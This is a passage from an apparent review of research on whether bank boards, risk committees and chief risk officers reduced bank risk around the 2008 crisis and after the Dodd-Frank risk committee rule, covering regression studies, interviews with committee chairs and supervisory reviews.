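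Judging risk-taking by a crisis can also mislead, because a gamble that pays off nine times in ten will look terrible in a study of the tenth time. The banks with financial experts on their boards gained in 2006 and lost in 2007 and 2008, and Minton and colleagues do not calculate whether shareholders came out ahead over the whole period. The answer matters less to the public, because the deposit insurer gets no share of the gains in good years.

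The result still casts some doubt on the post-crisis rules, which require one member of the risk committee to have experience managing risk at large financial firms. But that experience is narrower than expertise in finance. A former risk officer may behave differently from a former investment banker, and none of these studies separates the two.

### Risk committees and the chief risk officer's reporting line

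Few banks had a board risk committee before the crisis, and those that did gained no clear benefit from it. Of the 372 banks Aebi and colleagues studied, only 8% had one in 2006. Returns from July 2007 to December 2008 did not differ significantly between banks with and without a committee, or between banks with and without a chief risk officer among their top executives. Erkens and colleagues also found no significant link with returns in a test that included risk committees.

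Aebi and colleagues then looked more closely at 85 larger banks that disclosed more about how they managed risk. Among these banks, the number of risk committee meetings seemed to matter. In their main estimate, a bank with a risk committee did 31 points worse than one without, but the gap shrank by about 5 points for each meeting the committee held in 2006. Taken literally, a committee had to meet seven times a year before its bank did as well as a bank with none. A bank whose committee met four times, which is now the legal minimum, would have done more than 11 points worse than a bank with none.

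These figures are imprecise because only about 20 of the banks had a committee. Frequent meetings may also reflect a board that was already attentive. Still, the pattern somewhat supports the idea that an inactive committee does little good.

The most often cited result from Aebi and colleagues' study is that banks whose chief risk officer (CRO) reported directly to the board had returns about 24 points higher than the rest, while those whose CRO reported to the chief executive had returns about 28 points lower. Return on equity, an accounting measure of profit, showed the same pattern. Their explanation is that a chief executive who wants growth will not give a subordinate's warnings enough attention, so the warnings need another route to the board.

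That is plausible, and it bears directly on information dependence, but the evidence is very limited. Seven banks had a CRO who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. With groups this small, one or two unusual banks could produce most of the difference.

Banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive did worst of all, even compared with banks that had no CRO. This is also puzzling. Most banks at the time had no CRO, only a head of risk who usually reported to the chief financial officer and had no influence on strategy. A CRO under the chief executive should have been better placed than that, if access to the top is what makes a risk officer effective. A chief executive's control may be more harmful than neglect, but chance is at least as good an explanation. Regulation YY later required the CRO to report to both the risk committee and the chief executive,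 and comparing banks that used one line or the other gives little guidance on how the combination works.

### An index of how strong the risk function is

The strongest evidence that internal oversight reduces risk comes from Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. They studied the 72 listed companies among the 100 largest American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they went through the companies' filings to collect six facts:

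- whether the company had a CRO or someone with an equivalent job;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether he or she was among the five highest-paid executives;
- how large the CRO's pay was compared with the chief executive's, leaving out the CRO's shares and options;
- whether at least one independent director on the board committee responsible for risk had experience in banking or finance;
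- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the companies that year.

They combined the six facts into a single risk management index using principal component analysis, which weights the facts so that their sum captures as much as possible of what they have in common. The researchers therefore did not have to decide which fact matters most. However, the weights reflect how the facts vary together across banks, which may not match how much each one does to control risk.

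Ellul and Yerramilli used the chief risk officer's (CRO's) pay and rank to measure influence, reasoning that a bank that pays its CRO like a senior executive probably listens to that person. Companies have to disclose the pay of only their five best-paid executives, so if the CRO was not among them, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed pay just below that of the fifth. This probably makes weak CROs look stronger than they were, which should make a link between CRO influence and lower risk harder to find.

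Their main outcome is tail risk. For each company and year, they took the 5% of trading days on which its shares did worst, about 12 or 13 days, and averaged the losses. The average across the sample was 4.7%. If *W* is the set of those days and *r* is the return on each day, then:

Tail risk = −(average of *r* over the days in *W*)

Companies with a stronger risk function in 2005 and 2006 did better in the crisis on nearly every measure. A one-standard-deviation increase in the index was associated with about 11% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. These companies also had higher profits, better stock returns and fewer bad loans (loans at least 90 days overdue or on which the bank had stopped counting interest). Ellul and Yerramilli advise caution about the size of these differences, because the estimates come from comparing different companies over only two years.

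Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, a one-standard-deviation increase in the index was associated with 5% to 13% lower tail risk the following year, depending on the method. For the average company, the loss on a typical bad day would fall from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%. That is a real improvement, but it would hardly save a bank heading for failure.

Companies with stronger risk functions appeared to own fewer of the riskier mortgage securities, those not backed by a government-sponsored agency, but the difference was not significant once Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for the disproportionately large holdings of the very largest companies. It therefore remains unclear which risks the stronger risk functions avoided.

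Four of the index's six parts describe the CRO, and only two describe the board committee. That committee could also be a combined audit and risk committee, which the Dodd-Frank rules no longer allow at the banks they cover. A strong result for the index is therefore mainly evidence about senior, well-paid risk officers, and it does not show that a committee of outside directors adds anything.

In the same data, companies with more independent boards had stronger risk functions, which is some evidence that independent directors demand better internal controls. But companies whose independent directors had more financial experience had weaker risk functions. Ellul and Yerramilli interpret this as substitution, in which boards with financial experts feel less need to build up the risk function. If they are right, this could partly explain why expert boards did poorly in the crisis, since their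 directors may have relied on their own judgment instead of a strong risk officer's.

### Stock returns, tail risk and public losses

The studies seem to disagree partly because they measure different things. Stock returns include gains as well as losses, but only those of shareholders. Tail risk leaves out the good days, so it is a closer measure of safety, but it is still based on share prices. Public losses are what the deposit insurer and taxpayers pay once the shareholders and other creditors who bear losses first have been wiped out. Two banks could have equally bad days on the stock market and cost the public very different amounts, because one had more capital and the other more insured deposits.

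The features of boards and risk functions line up differently on each.

| Before the crisis, the bank had | Crisis stock returns | Risk in share prices | Capital and public aid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A more independent board | Lower in Erkens and colleagues, mixed elsewhere | Lower, or no link | More new equity, but also more likely to receive public aid |
| More financial experts among independent directors | Lower | Higher | Thinner capital at larger banks; no link with public aid |
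| A stronger risk function | Higher | Lower | Thinner capital; no test of public aid |
| A board risk committee | No clear link | No clear link | No link with public aid |

Banks with more independent directors had lower stock returns in the crisis, but on the other measures independent directors look harmless or mildly useful. Financial experts look worse the more one cares about safety, at least in the data up to 2008. Of the four, only a stronger risk function went with both higher returns and lower share-price risk during the crisis. Companies with stronger risk functions had thinner capital, which suggests to Ellul and Yerramilli that risk controls and capital are substitutes. They also found no link between their index of risk-function strength and stock returns in normal years, so shareholders had little reason to reward a strong risk function before they needed it.

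Minton and colleagues' 2010 draft shows that banks with more independent boards were more likely to receive money from the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the federal bailout that began in October 2008. These banks may have been in worse condition, but there are other possible explanations. The program was also open to banks that were not in default, and it offered them relatively cheap capital at the worst point of the crisis. The government may have preferred to give this capital to banks with respectable boards, and boards that were eager to raise capital from private investors might also have been quick to accept it from the government. A bank that received aid did not necessarily cost the public money, and none of these studies measures the final cost to the public.

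Government aid can also make a bank's stock return look better than its decisions deserved, because a rescue can leave shareholders with some value at a bank that would otherwise have failed. Erkens and colleagues ended their main test in September 2008 partly for this reason. Their result was much the same when they extended the test to December, which suggests that the rescues did not cause it.

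### How a cautious culture can look like good governance

All these results are subject to endogeneity, because each bank chose its own directors and risk officers. Measuring the board in 2006 ensures that losses in 2008 did not change it, but something else about the bank could still have shaped both its board and its losses.

Suppose one bank had a cautious culture and another an aggressive one. The cautious culture led the first bank both to lend carefully and to pay its chief risk officer (CRO) well, while the second bank did neither. The bank with the stronger risk function would have had smaller losses, even if its CRO never stopped a loan. If the law then required the aggressive bank to hire a highly paid CRO, its losses might not change.

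The bias can also make an effective risk function look useless. A bank that trades a lot of derivatives may build a strong risk function because it knows it is exposed. It could then lose more than a simple lender with no CRO, even though it would have lost still more without the risk function.

Ellul and Yerramilli tested which of these was more common by looking at what banks did after 1998, when financial turmoil in Russia caused heavy losses at many of them. If banks match their risk functions to their risks, those that suffered most should have strengthened their controls most afterward. Instead, from 1999 to 2009, the banks with high tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk functions than other banks of similar size and improved them no faster. Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2011) found that banks that did badly in 1998 tended to do badly again in 2007 and 2008. These findings look like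 the result of a lasting difference in culture, so the example of the cautious bank is a serious worry.

Ellul and Yerramilli's best answer to the objection about culture is to compare each bank with itself over time. A culture that never changes cannot explain why the same bank has lower tail risk in the years after its risk function gets stronger. The link held in this comparison, which is the source of the 13% estimate. But culture can change. After a scare, a bank might cut its risks and promote its CRO in the same year, and the cuts would then be wrongly attributed to the promotion. Further statistical tests suggested that such changes could not explain the whole link, although Ellul and Yerramilli admit that the effects of culture and the risk function are very difficult to separate in practice.

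The other studies do less to rule out alternative explanations for their results. Aebi and colleagues had data on each bank's governance at only one point in time, and they say they know of no valid instrument, which is an outside influence that would change a bank's governance without otherwise affecting its results. Minton and colleagues could not compare each bank with itself over time because boards change too little from year to year. Their finding on experts is especially open to doubt, since a bank that plans to move into complicated securities has good reason to recruit directors who understand them. In the 2014 version, they rule out one form of this problem, in which a powerful chief executive picks experts who will approve whatever he or she wants. But the same pattern would still appear if a bank's shareholders and directors all wanted more risk.

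Erkens and colleagues argue that the problem is smaller in their case because the crisis came from outside the firms, and because they can point to a specific action, the sale of new shares, that connects independent boards to lower returns. This makes their account more convincing than a bare correlation, but it does not show that the independent directors pushed for the sale. Supervisors, for example, might have pressed harder for new capital at the kind of firm that also had many outside directors.

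A better test needs banks whose governance changed for reasons unrelated to their appetite for risk. The Dodd-Frank Act created some by requiring risk committees at banks that had not chosen to have them.

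## Tests of whether the Dodd-Frank requirement reduced bank risk

The Dodd-Frank requirement created a natural experiment because it forced some banks to add a risk committee, while similar banks already had one. If risk committees make banks safer, risk should have fallen more at the banks that had to add one.

This avoids some of the problems of comparing banks in the crisis, but committees were not randomly assigned. The banks without one in 2010 had chosen not to have one, and they tended to be smaller and simpler than the banks with one.

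### Comparing the change at two groups of banks

The main study, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2024), found no evidence that either the risk committee or the chief risk officer (CRO) had a causal effect on bank risk. An earlier version, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), uses data from 2005 to 2015 and describes the sample and estimates in detail.

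The researchers began with 94 listed bank holding companies. Of these, 52 had at least $10 billion in assets both when the law passed and in June 2014, the date that determined which banks the rule covered. In 2010, 38 of the 52 already had a risk committee and 14 did not. Banks had until 2015 to comply, so the researchers left out the years between the law and each bank's compliance. For a bank that set up its committee in 2012, for example, they counted 2010 and earlier as "before" and 2013 onward as "after."

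The main measure of risk is volatility, the standard deviation of a bank's daily stock returns over a year. The simplest version of the test uses only four averages.

| Average daily volatility | 38 banks that already had a committee | 14 banks that had to add one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| After | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Change | −1.3 points | −0.9 points |

Volatility fell by 0.9 points at the 14 banks that had to add a committee and by 1.3 points at the banks that already had one. It therefore fell by 0.4 points less where the law had forced a change, although this difference is not statistically significant. This method, called difference-in-differences, uses the banks that already had a committee to estimate what would have happened at the other 14 without the requirement.

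A regression does the same thing while allowing for other differences between the banks:

Risk = β₀ + β₁ Required + β₂ After + β₃ (Required × After) + controls + bank effects + error

*Required* is 1 for banks that had to add a committee and 0 for the others, so β₁ measures how the two groups differed from the start. *After* is 1 in the later years, so β₂ measures the change that all the banks shared. Their product is 1 only for a bank that had to add a committee, in the years after it did so. Its coefficient, β₃, is the estimated effect of the requirement and should be negative if the requirement reduced risk. The controls include the bank's size, profits, capital, loans and deposits. The bank effects give each bank its own constant, which accounts for lasting differences such as a cautious culture (and makes β₁ redundant).

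Balasubramanyan and colleagues ran this regression once counting any risk committee and once counting only those that met three of the law's requirements: they dealt only with risk, had an independent chair and met at least four times a year. They could not judge from public filings whether the members understood risk. They also tested the CRO requirement on the 23 banks with at least $50 billion in assets, 19 of which already had a CRO.

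The table gives their estimates of β₃ in percentage points, with approximate 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Each interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, where the standard error is the estimate divided by its t-statistic.

| Measure of risk (median) | Any risk committee | Committee that met three of the law's tests | CRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daily volatility (1.7%) | +0.1 (−0.1 to +0.3) | −0.1 (−0.3 to +0.1) | +0.4 (+0.2 to +0.6) |
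| Tail risk (3.6%) | +0.4 (−0.4 to +1.2) | −0.3 (−1.1 to +0.5) | +1.0 (+0.4 to +1.6) |
| Chance of default within a year (0.41%) | −0.12 (−0.24 to 0.00) | −0.22 (−0.42 to −0.02) | +0.11 (−0.16 to +0.38) |

The committee had no clear effect in either direction on the two measures based on stock returns, or on a fourth measure, the amount of derivatives a bank held for trading.

The study's best evidence that the requirement did some good is the change in banks' chance of default, as estimated by a Moody's model. It fell by an extra 0.22 points, about half the median, at banks that had to adopt a committee meeting the three tests. Balasubramanyan and colleagues give this result little weight. They write that it disappears when they leave out 2008 and 2009, but their own table for those years shows a statistically significant drop of 0.24 points for committees of any kind. A better reason for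 doubt is that the result depends on the controls. Without them, the chance of default fell more at the comparison banks.

### Why the chief risk officer appeared to raise risk

More surprisingly, volatility at the four banks that had to name a CRO was 0.4 points higher than the comparison predicted, an increase of 23% over the median. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), who found that banks that hired a CRO between 1995 and 2010 took on more risk in derivatives. Pernell and her co-authors attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take risks.

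That explanation is probably unnecessary. The 19 banks that already had a CRO were hit harder in the crisis, so their volatility had further to fall afterward, and the four other banks look worse only by comparison. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues removed 2008 and 2009, the estimate for the CRO changed from +0.4 points to −0.1 and was no longer significant. With only four affected banks, the usual standard errors also tend to make a result look more certain than it is.

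The crisis years raise a similar problem for the committee test. Difference-in-differences assumes that, without the law, risk would have moved in parallel in both groups. Risk did move in parallel before the crisis, but during the crisis it rose more at the banks that already had a committee. Risk then also fell more at those banks, which could have hidden a benefit at the others. Leaving out 2008 and 2009 mostly removes this problem, and the estimated effect of a committee on volatility is then almost exactly zero.

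Leaving out the crisis years also makes the overall fall in volatility much smaller. Among the banks in the committee test, volatility fell by 1.1 points after 2010, after controls, when the crisis is included, but by only 0.2 points when it is left out. Banks did become less risky after Dodd-Frank, but most of the improvement came from the end of the crisis, and it was no greater at banks that had to add a committee.

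The published study extends the data to 2018 and adds bad loans as a fifth measure of risk. The researchers report 120 versions of their tests in their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of them, significantly higher in 14% and not significantly different in the other 83%. These versions reuse the same few banks, so they are far from 120 separate pieces of evidence, but they show that the overall finding does not depend on one choice of measure or method.

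### Comparing banks on either side of $10 billion

Balasubramanyan and colleagues also used regression discontinuity, which takes advantage of the fact that the rule started at a fixed size. A bank with $9.9 billion in assets should be much like one with $10.1 billion, except that only the larger one needed a committee. If committees reduce risk, average risk should drop suddenly at $10 billion. The regression is:

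Risk = λ₀ + λ₁ Above + λ₂ Size + controls + error

*Above* is 1 for banks over the $10 billion threshold. The size term accounts for gradual changes in risk as banks get larger, so λ₁ measures only a jump at the threshold. The researchers also tried a curved relationship with size, because a sharp bend could otherwise look like a jump.

Average volatility did not jump at $10 billion in assets. It was 1.9% both for banks with $6.5 billion to $10 billion and for those with $10 billion to $13.5 billion. However, the test is weak because it has only 69 to 75 observations, each of one bank in one year. It covers banks with between $3 billion and $17 billion, but excludes those that had a committee before the law and drops smaller ones once they adopted one voluntarily. For committees that met the three tests, the estimated effect is −0.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from roughly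 −1.0 to +0.6. Typical volatility is 1.7%, so the requirement could have cut risk by more than half or raised it by a third.

These exclusions also weaken the method's main advantage, which is that banks just above and just below a threshold are comparable because they differ only in size. Once the sample depends on which banks chose to have a committee, the two groups may differ in other ways.

Even with more banks, it would be hard to attribute a jump to the committee, because several other rules also began at $10 billion. Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* describes how American bank regulation relies on many asset thresholds. Banks of that size had to run annual stress tests, came under the federal consumer protection bureau and faced a cap on the fees they could charge for debit card payments. A bank near the threshold might limit its growth to avoid all of these rules.

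The researchers could not run the threshold test for the CRO requirement because only two suitable banks were below $50 billion and only one was above it.

### Banks that chose a committee and banks that had to add one

Stulz and his co-authors asked the slightly different question of whether risk committees work better at banks that wanted them. They began with the crisis. In 2006, their sample had 61 banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and 24 of them had a risk committee. The law would have required the other 37 to have one if it had been in force then.

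The 24 banks did not have lower volatility, lower tail risk, fewer bad loans or smaller loan losses in 2007 and 2008 than similar banks without a committee. Their stock returns were no better, and their return on assets was lower. This agrees with what Aebi and colleagues found for the same period. But missing data reduced the test to 77 observations over two years, or about 40 banks, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers controlled for complexity and capital, but banks that expected trouble for other reasons might have been more likely to set up a committee.

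They then followed large banks from 2003 to 2018 and compared each bank before and after it set up a risk committee. They treated committees that started before 2010 as voluntary and later ones as a response to the law. They left out banks that already had a committee when they entered the sample, because the comparison requires data from before each bank had one.

| Outcome | Committee set up before 2010 | Committee set up in 2010 or later |
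| --- | --- | --- |
| Tail risk | Lower | No significant change |
| Stock volatility | Higher | No significant change |
| Return on equity and stock return | Lower | No significant change |
| With more risk experts on the committee | Fewer bad loans, higher Sharpe ratio | More loan losses, higher return on assets and equity |

The results for the later committees support Balasubramanyan and colleagues' conclusion. Banks that set up a committee after the law did not become less risky on any measure. Those with more experts on the committee had larger loan losses and higher profits, which could mean they took more risk and earned more for it.

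The results for banks that adopted a risk committee voluntarily are more mixed than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, these banks had lower risk, especially when committee members had more expertise. In the results, their tail risk fell, meaning that losses on their worst 5% of days became smaller, but their share prices became more volatile overall. Both can happen because volatility covers every day, including the good ones. Expertise had no significant link with tail risk, but it was associated with fewer bad loans and a higher Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk.

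The link between the committee's expertise and bad loans is large. Moving from a committee with no experts to one where half the members are experts would reduce bad loans by 0.25% of the bank's assets, when the average was about 0.5%. But the definition of an expert is broad enough to include anyone who has an MBA, has served on another firm's risk committee, or has been another firm's chief financial officer or treasurer. An MBA alone seems unlikely to make such a difference, so the committee's expertise may partly be a sign of a well-run bank.

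The main reason for caution about the early adopters is that they chose to set up risk committees. A board that has decided to take risk more seriously may set up a committee and tell managers to lend more carefully in the same year, so comparing each bank with itself over time does not isolate the committee's effect.

Timing is another difficulty, because "before 2010" includes the crisis years of 2008 and 2009, when some banks set up their committees. A bank that had just suffered large losses would probably have had lower tail risk a few years later whatever its board did. Some of these committees may also not have been entirely voluntary, since supervisors could have pressed for them before Congress acted. In an earlier draft, which used more banks and different controls, the same four economists found no significant change in tail risk even among the early adopters.

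It is plausible that voluntary committees reduce risk more than required ones do, and this fits the theory that most banks without a committee had little use for one. But the evidence that voluntary committees reduce risk is much weaker than the evidence that required ones made no large difference.

### What changed when banks separated audit from risk

The requirement does seem to have affected banks' financial reporting. Before the law, many banks' audit committees also oversaw risk, and section 165(h) made the banks give that job to a separate committee. In *Audit Committee Oversight and Bank Financial Reporting Quality* (2021), Chronopoulos, Rempoutsika and Wilson tested whether banks' accounts became more reliable once their audit committees had less to do.

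The researchers compared 23 banks that had a joint audit and risk committee in 2009 with 22 that already had separate ones, using data from 2007 to 2016. They measured managers' discretion over loan loss provisions, the amounts that banks set aside for loans they expect to go bad. Managers have some choice about these amounts, so they can set aside too much in a good year and use the excess to increase profits later. The researchers estimated what each bank's provisions should have been, given its loans and the state of the economy, and treated any gap between the estimate and the actual amount as the managers' discretion.

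The gap shrank by 0.22% of loans at the banks that had to separate the committees, relative to the others. This is a large effect, since the average gap in the sample was 0.26%. The improvement was weaker at banks whose audit committee members also sat on many other committees or boards, which supports the idea that directors do the job better when they have time for it.

Better accounts could reduce information dependence a little, since directors and investors both rely on them. But a bank can make more accurate provisions without taking less risk. Nearly all the change came from banks that had been setting aside too much. Stopping made their profits a more accurate measure of performance but left them with smaller reserves against future losses. The researchers considered whether the extra provisions had been a prudent response to riskier loans and concluded that they had not.

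The timing is also in some doubt, because the study treats 2010 as the start of the change, though banks had until 2015 to separate the committees. Some of the improvement may therefore have come before the new committees existed, perhaps because provisions were easier to predict once the crisis was over.

Both research teams began with 52 banks over $10 billion but classified them differently. Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted 14 without a risk committee in 2010, while Chronopoulos and his co-authors counted 23 with a joint committee in 2009. With so few banks, reading a few company filings differently can change a study's results.

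### The higher threshold of 2018

In May 2018, Congress made a reverse test possible by raising the threshold for requiring a risk committee from $10 billion to $50 billion. The change took effect immediately, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Regulatory Relief Bill Enacted* (2018). If the committees had been keeping risk lower, risk should have risen at banks between the two thresholds that dissolved or neglected their committees. But the same law also freed these banks from required stress tests, according to Bank Director's *Banks Regain Sovereignty Over Risk Practices*, so researchers would struggle to separate the two effects.

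*Regulatory Oversight and Bank Risk* (Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz, 2022) studies the 2018 law's effect on larger banks, those with $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. The law relaxed several rules for these banks, including those on capital planning, company-run stress tests and plans for winding up a failed bank. The study compares them with banks of $10 billion to $50 billion, which it treats as unaffected by the law. But these smaller banks are the ones that no longer needed a risk committee, so the study cannot show what happened when that requirement ended.

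*Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk* (Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz, 2022), another version of the study, compares 20 large banks with 71 smaller ones. It measures risk by the growth of risk-weighted assets, in which riskier loans and securities count for more. After the law, these assets grew about 2 percentage points a quarter faster at the large banks than at the smaller ones, compared with average growth of about 2.5% a quarter. The large banks also became more profitable and spent less on compliance.

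The result bears indirectly on the committee requirement. The large banks still needed a risk committee, and the Federal Reserve kept the CRO requirement for them, although the study lists it among the rules that were lifted. Their risk still grew faster once other rules were relaxed. If the estimates are right, those other rules had provided part of the restraint, and the committee and the CRO were not enough on their own to keep risk where it had been.

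The increase was smaller at banks with better governance scores from a commercial rating company. The scores cover executive pay, takeover defenses and social responsibility as well as board structure, so this result is only weak evidence that good internal oversight can partly replace regulation, and we can learn little from it about risk committees.

### How large an effect the tests could have missed

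A result that is not statistically significant may mean that the requirement had no effect or that the data could not detect its effect. The confidence intervals help distinguish between the two. Ellul and Yerramilli found that a stronger risk function was associated with 5% to 13% lower tail risk. In Balasubramanyan and colleagues' sample, where average tail risk was 4.9%, that would be a fall of about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. The interval for committees that met the three tests extends to a fall of 1.1 points, so it includes that whole range. The interval for committees of any kind extends to a fall of 0.4 points, so it includes only the smaller benefits.

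The tests are more informative about large effects. If the requirement had cut volatility or tail risk by much more than a quarter at the banks that had to comply, the difference-in-differences estimates would probably have shown it. They showed no reduction that large, which suggests that the committees did not transform risk-taking.

Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz cite Jiang (2020), who found that risk committees set up after Dodd-Frank reduced banks' tail risk and two other measures of risk. This conflicts with both main studies. Few banks were affected, which limits any study of this question, including Jiang's, and the main studies do not settle the question on their own.

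Other post-crisis rules could also have hidden a benefit from risk committees. Stress tests, higher capital requirements and limits on banks' trading for their own profit all arrived at around the same time. Difference-in-differences removes their effects only if they changed both groups of banks equally, as Balasubramanyan and colleagues acknowledge. The banks that already had committees, which served as the comparison group, were probably larger on average, and the largest banks faced the toughest tests and capital rules. If those rules reduced risk more at the comparison banks, the committees at the other banks would have looked less useful than they were.

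The comparison banks were also paying more attention to risk. The word "risk" appeared in their filings to shareholders an average of 261 times before the law and 426 times after it. At the banks that had to add a committee, the average rose from 173 to 306. Some of the increase was surely boilerplate, but the law also set new standards for existing committees, so both groups may have improved their oversight. If so, the tests measured only the extra effect of starting a committee.

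The estimates apply most directly to banks that did not want a committee. LeBow College of Business' *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023), a summary of the study from one of the researchers' universities, raises the possibility that the banks with the most to gain had a committee before the law. If so, the requirement could have achieved little even though committees are useful at other banks. That would be a reason to doubt the rule, but it would not justify a large and complex bank abolishing its committee.

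The most serious limitation is that neither main study has data on the new committees during a crisis like that of 2008. The data end in 2018 at the latest, after several fairly calm years for banks. If a committee questioned a dangerous concentration of loans during those years, the share price might show no visible effect until the loans went bad. The committee's main benefit could be preventing a failure that would otherwise happen once in several decades.

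That benefit would be hard to detect. Suppose each of the 14 banks had a 1% chance of failing each year, and a committee cut this to 0.5%. Over five years, the chance of seeing no failures at all would be about 50% without the committees and 70% with them. Researchers could not tell from a single history that the committees had halved the risk. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also removed banks that failed or were acquired from their 2019 sample, so their tests compare only survivors and would have missed some of the failures that Congress wanted risk committees to prevent.

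## Interviews and supervisory reviews of how risk committees work

Stulz and his co-authors asked the chairs of risk committees about their work, because share prices and loan losses show little of what happens inside a committee. Chairs have good reason to describe their own work favorably. Other evidence comes from supervisors, who have reviewed bank boards from the outside, and from two economists, who have read the minutes of board meetings at another group of companies.

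### How the researchers questioned the chairs

Stulz and his co-authors started with 203 listed American financial firms that had a board committee with "risk" in its name in November 2016. In 2017 they interviewed the chairs of 19 of these committees, 14 of them at banks or savings institutions. The median firm had $17.7 billion in assets. One co-author did all the interviews, mostly by phone, and they averaged more than two hours. Most questions were open-ended, but the chairs answered some with a rating from 1 to 5. The researchers promised them anonymity.

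The 2021 draft of the study describes its 20 chairs in more detail. Nine agreed to take part after a cold call, and the other 11 were direct or indirect contacts of a co-author. Only one had been a CRO, and only one had a certification in risk management. Half were retired, and most of the others were chief executives of other firms.

For the published version, the researchers also had two language models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the 14 bank transcripts. The models answered "yes," "no" or "no evidence" to ten questions about each transcript. The researchers dropped the "no evidence" answers, calculated the share of the remaining answers that were "yes" and averaged the two models' results.

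| Question | Result |
| --- | --- |
| *Chairs' own answers* | |
| Main contact at the firm | The CRO, for all 18 who answered |
| Share of meeting time spent on regulatory matters (banks only) | 53.7% on average |
| How often the committee disagrees with management on risk policy (1 = never) | 1.7 |
| How hard it is to stay skeptical (1 = easy) | 2 |
| *Answers coded by the language models* | |
| Chair talks to the CRO outside meetings without the chief executive | 100% yes |
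| Chair or members talk to the CRO's staff without the CRO or chief executive | 65% yes |
| CRO reports to the committee | 63% yes |
| Tasks set by regulators take a lot of time | 82% yes |
| Committee has enough meeting time for new issues | 38% yes (GPT-5 Mini), 75% yes (Gemini) |

The percentages make the coded answers look more precise than they are. The two models coded the same transcripts very differently on whether committees had time for new issues. The 65% figure for contact with the CRO's staff is based on only six transcripts for one model and eight for the other, so it represents about four or five banks.

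The 63% for reporting lines is also hard to interpret. The researchers read the charters of 12 of the 14 banks' committees, and in every one the CRO reported to the committee in some form. Some chairs may have described a CRO who presents reports to the committee but answers to the chief executive. The models may also have misread what the chairs said.

Much of the time spent on regulation went to problems that inspectors had raised and to preparing for the next inspection. A committee that met four times a year for three hours each time would have about five and a half hours a year left after regulation for everything else. But regulatory topics are often risk topics too. One chair said that regulators' concerns were on the agenda for good reason, while another complained that regulators made the committee focus on less risky areas.

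### Active monitors or a committee that trusts one manager

Stulz and his co-authors conclude that the chairs are active monitors. Unlike the free-riding directors in Fluck and Khanna's theory, these chairs phoned and visited the CRO between meetings, and none described a chief executive who obstructed their work. The chairs explained the lack of conflict by saying that they and the managers usually settled questions before the meeting. One chair could not recall any serious disagreement and attributed this partly to confidence in the bank's top people.

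The chairs relied less on the chief executive but heavily on the CRO, who is also a manager. Several said that a good relationship with the CRO was essential because it meant they heard about problems early. That is plausible, and Adams and Ferreira's model also implies that managers tell friendly overseers more. But a chair who values the relationship may be slower to doubt what the CRO says. One chair argued that a CRO who was not straightforward with the committee could not last in the job, but this assumes that the committee would find out.

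The interviews are fairly good evidence against the simplest kind of rubber-stamping, in which directors read what managers send them and vote for it. They are much weaker evidence on whether the committees learn what managers would prefer to hide. In the 2021 draft, the chairs rated their confidence that they had the right information at 4.4 out of 5, but directors cannot judge information they have never seen. Wells Fargo's directors, for instance, received a report from which managers had left out important figures. Anonymity makes directors more candid in interviews, but they still can't report omissions they are unaware of.

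The chairs were also volunteers, and someone who runs an inactive committee has little reason to spend two hours discussing it with a researcher. The researchers did not report interviews with the CROs, who might have described the same relationships differently. Three of the four researchers disclosed ties to the industry, such as consulting for financial firms or chairing a bank's board. These ties may have helped them find willing chairs, but they are another reason to look for evidence from other sources.

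### What supervisors found

The Federal Reserve spent several years reviewing how boards worked, particularly at the largest banks, and published the results in August 2017 in its *Proposed Guidance on Supervisory Expectation for Boards of Directors*. It found that boards of large institutions had serious problems with the flow of information, especially when preparing for meetings, and that the quantity and complexity of the material could overwhelm them. It also described boards as "inherently disadvantaged" because they depend on senior managers for the quality and availability of information.

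Here the bank supervisor itself describes the same information dependence that the skeptic sees in the interviews. The notice also supports the chairs' complaints about regulation. Boards often spent a lot of time meeting supervisory expectations that had little to do with the board's main job, and the Federal Reserve accepted that its own guidance was partly responsible. It identified 27 supervisory letters containing more than 170 expectations for boards. Some gave the same duties to "the board and senior management," which left directors unsure which tasks were theirs.

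The notice gives no figures on how many boards had each problem. The review also drew partly on discussions with independent directors, so it is not entirely separate from directors' own accounts. But the Federal Reserve had little reason to exaggerate the burden of its own rules.

The Federal Reserve finished revising the guidance in February 2021. Of the 27 letters, it revised 12, made nine inactive and kept six, according to Mayer Brown's *US FRB Finalizes Board Effectiveness Guidance* (2021). On the same day it issued SR 21-3, *Supervisory Guidance on Board of Directors' Effectiveness* (2021), which supervisors use to rate the governance of the largest institutions. SR 21-3 gives examples of good practice but lets each board decide how to follow them.

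The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial regulators, had found similar weaknesses earlier. For its *Thematic Review on Risk Governance* (2013), national supervisors rated 36 large banks and broker-dealers against common criteria. About 78% of the firms met all the criteria for defining the board's responsibilities. Only 58% met all the criteria for the information that the board and risk committee received, and 53% for the risk committee's responsibilities.

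Firms had made the most progress on the easiest changes, such as rewriting the board's list of duties. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) said that supervisors needed to do more to assess whether boards' oversight was effective. Many firms reported that their chief risk officer (CRO) could "access" the board, but the reviewers could not tell how this worked in practice. Only a few firms said that the risk committee's chair helped to assess the CRO's performance.

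Firms also differed in how they checked the information that reached the board. Some had internal auditors or an outside firm verify it. Others relied on discussions with management, which had supplied the information.

The ratings are old, and supervisors may have been generous because they were judging firms they oversaw. The review also predates Regulation YY's requirement that the CRO report to the risk committee.

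### What board minutes record

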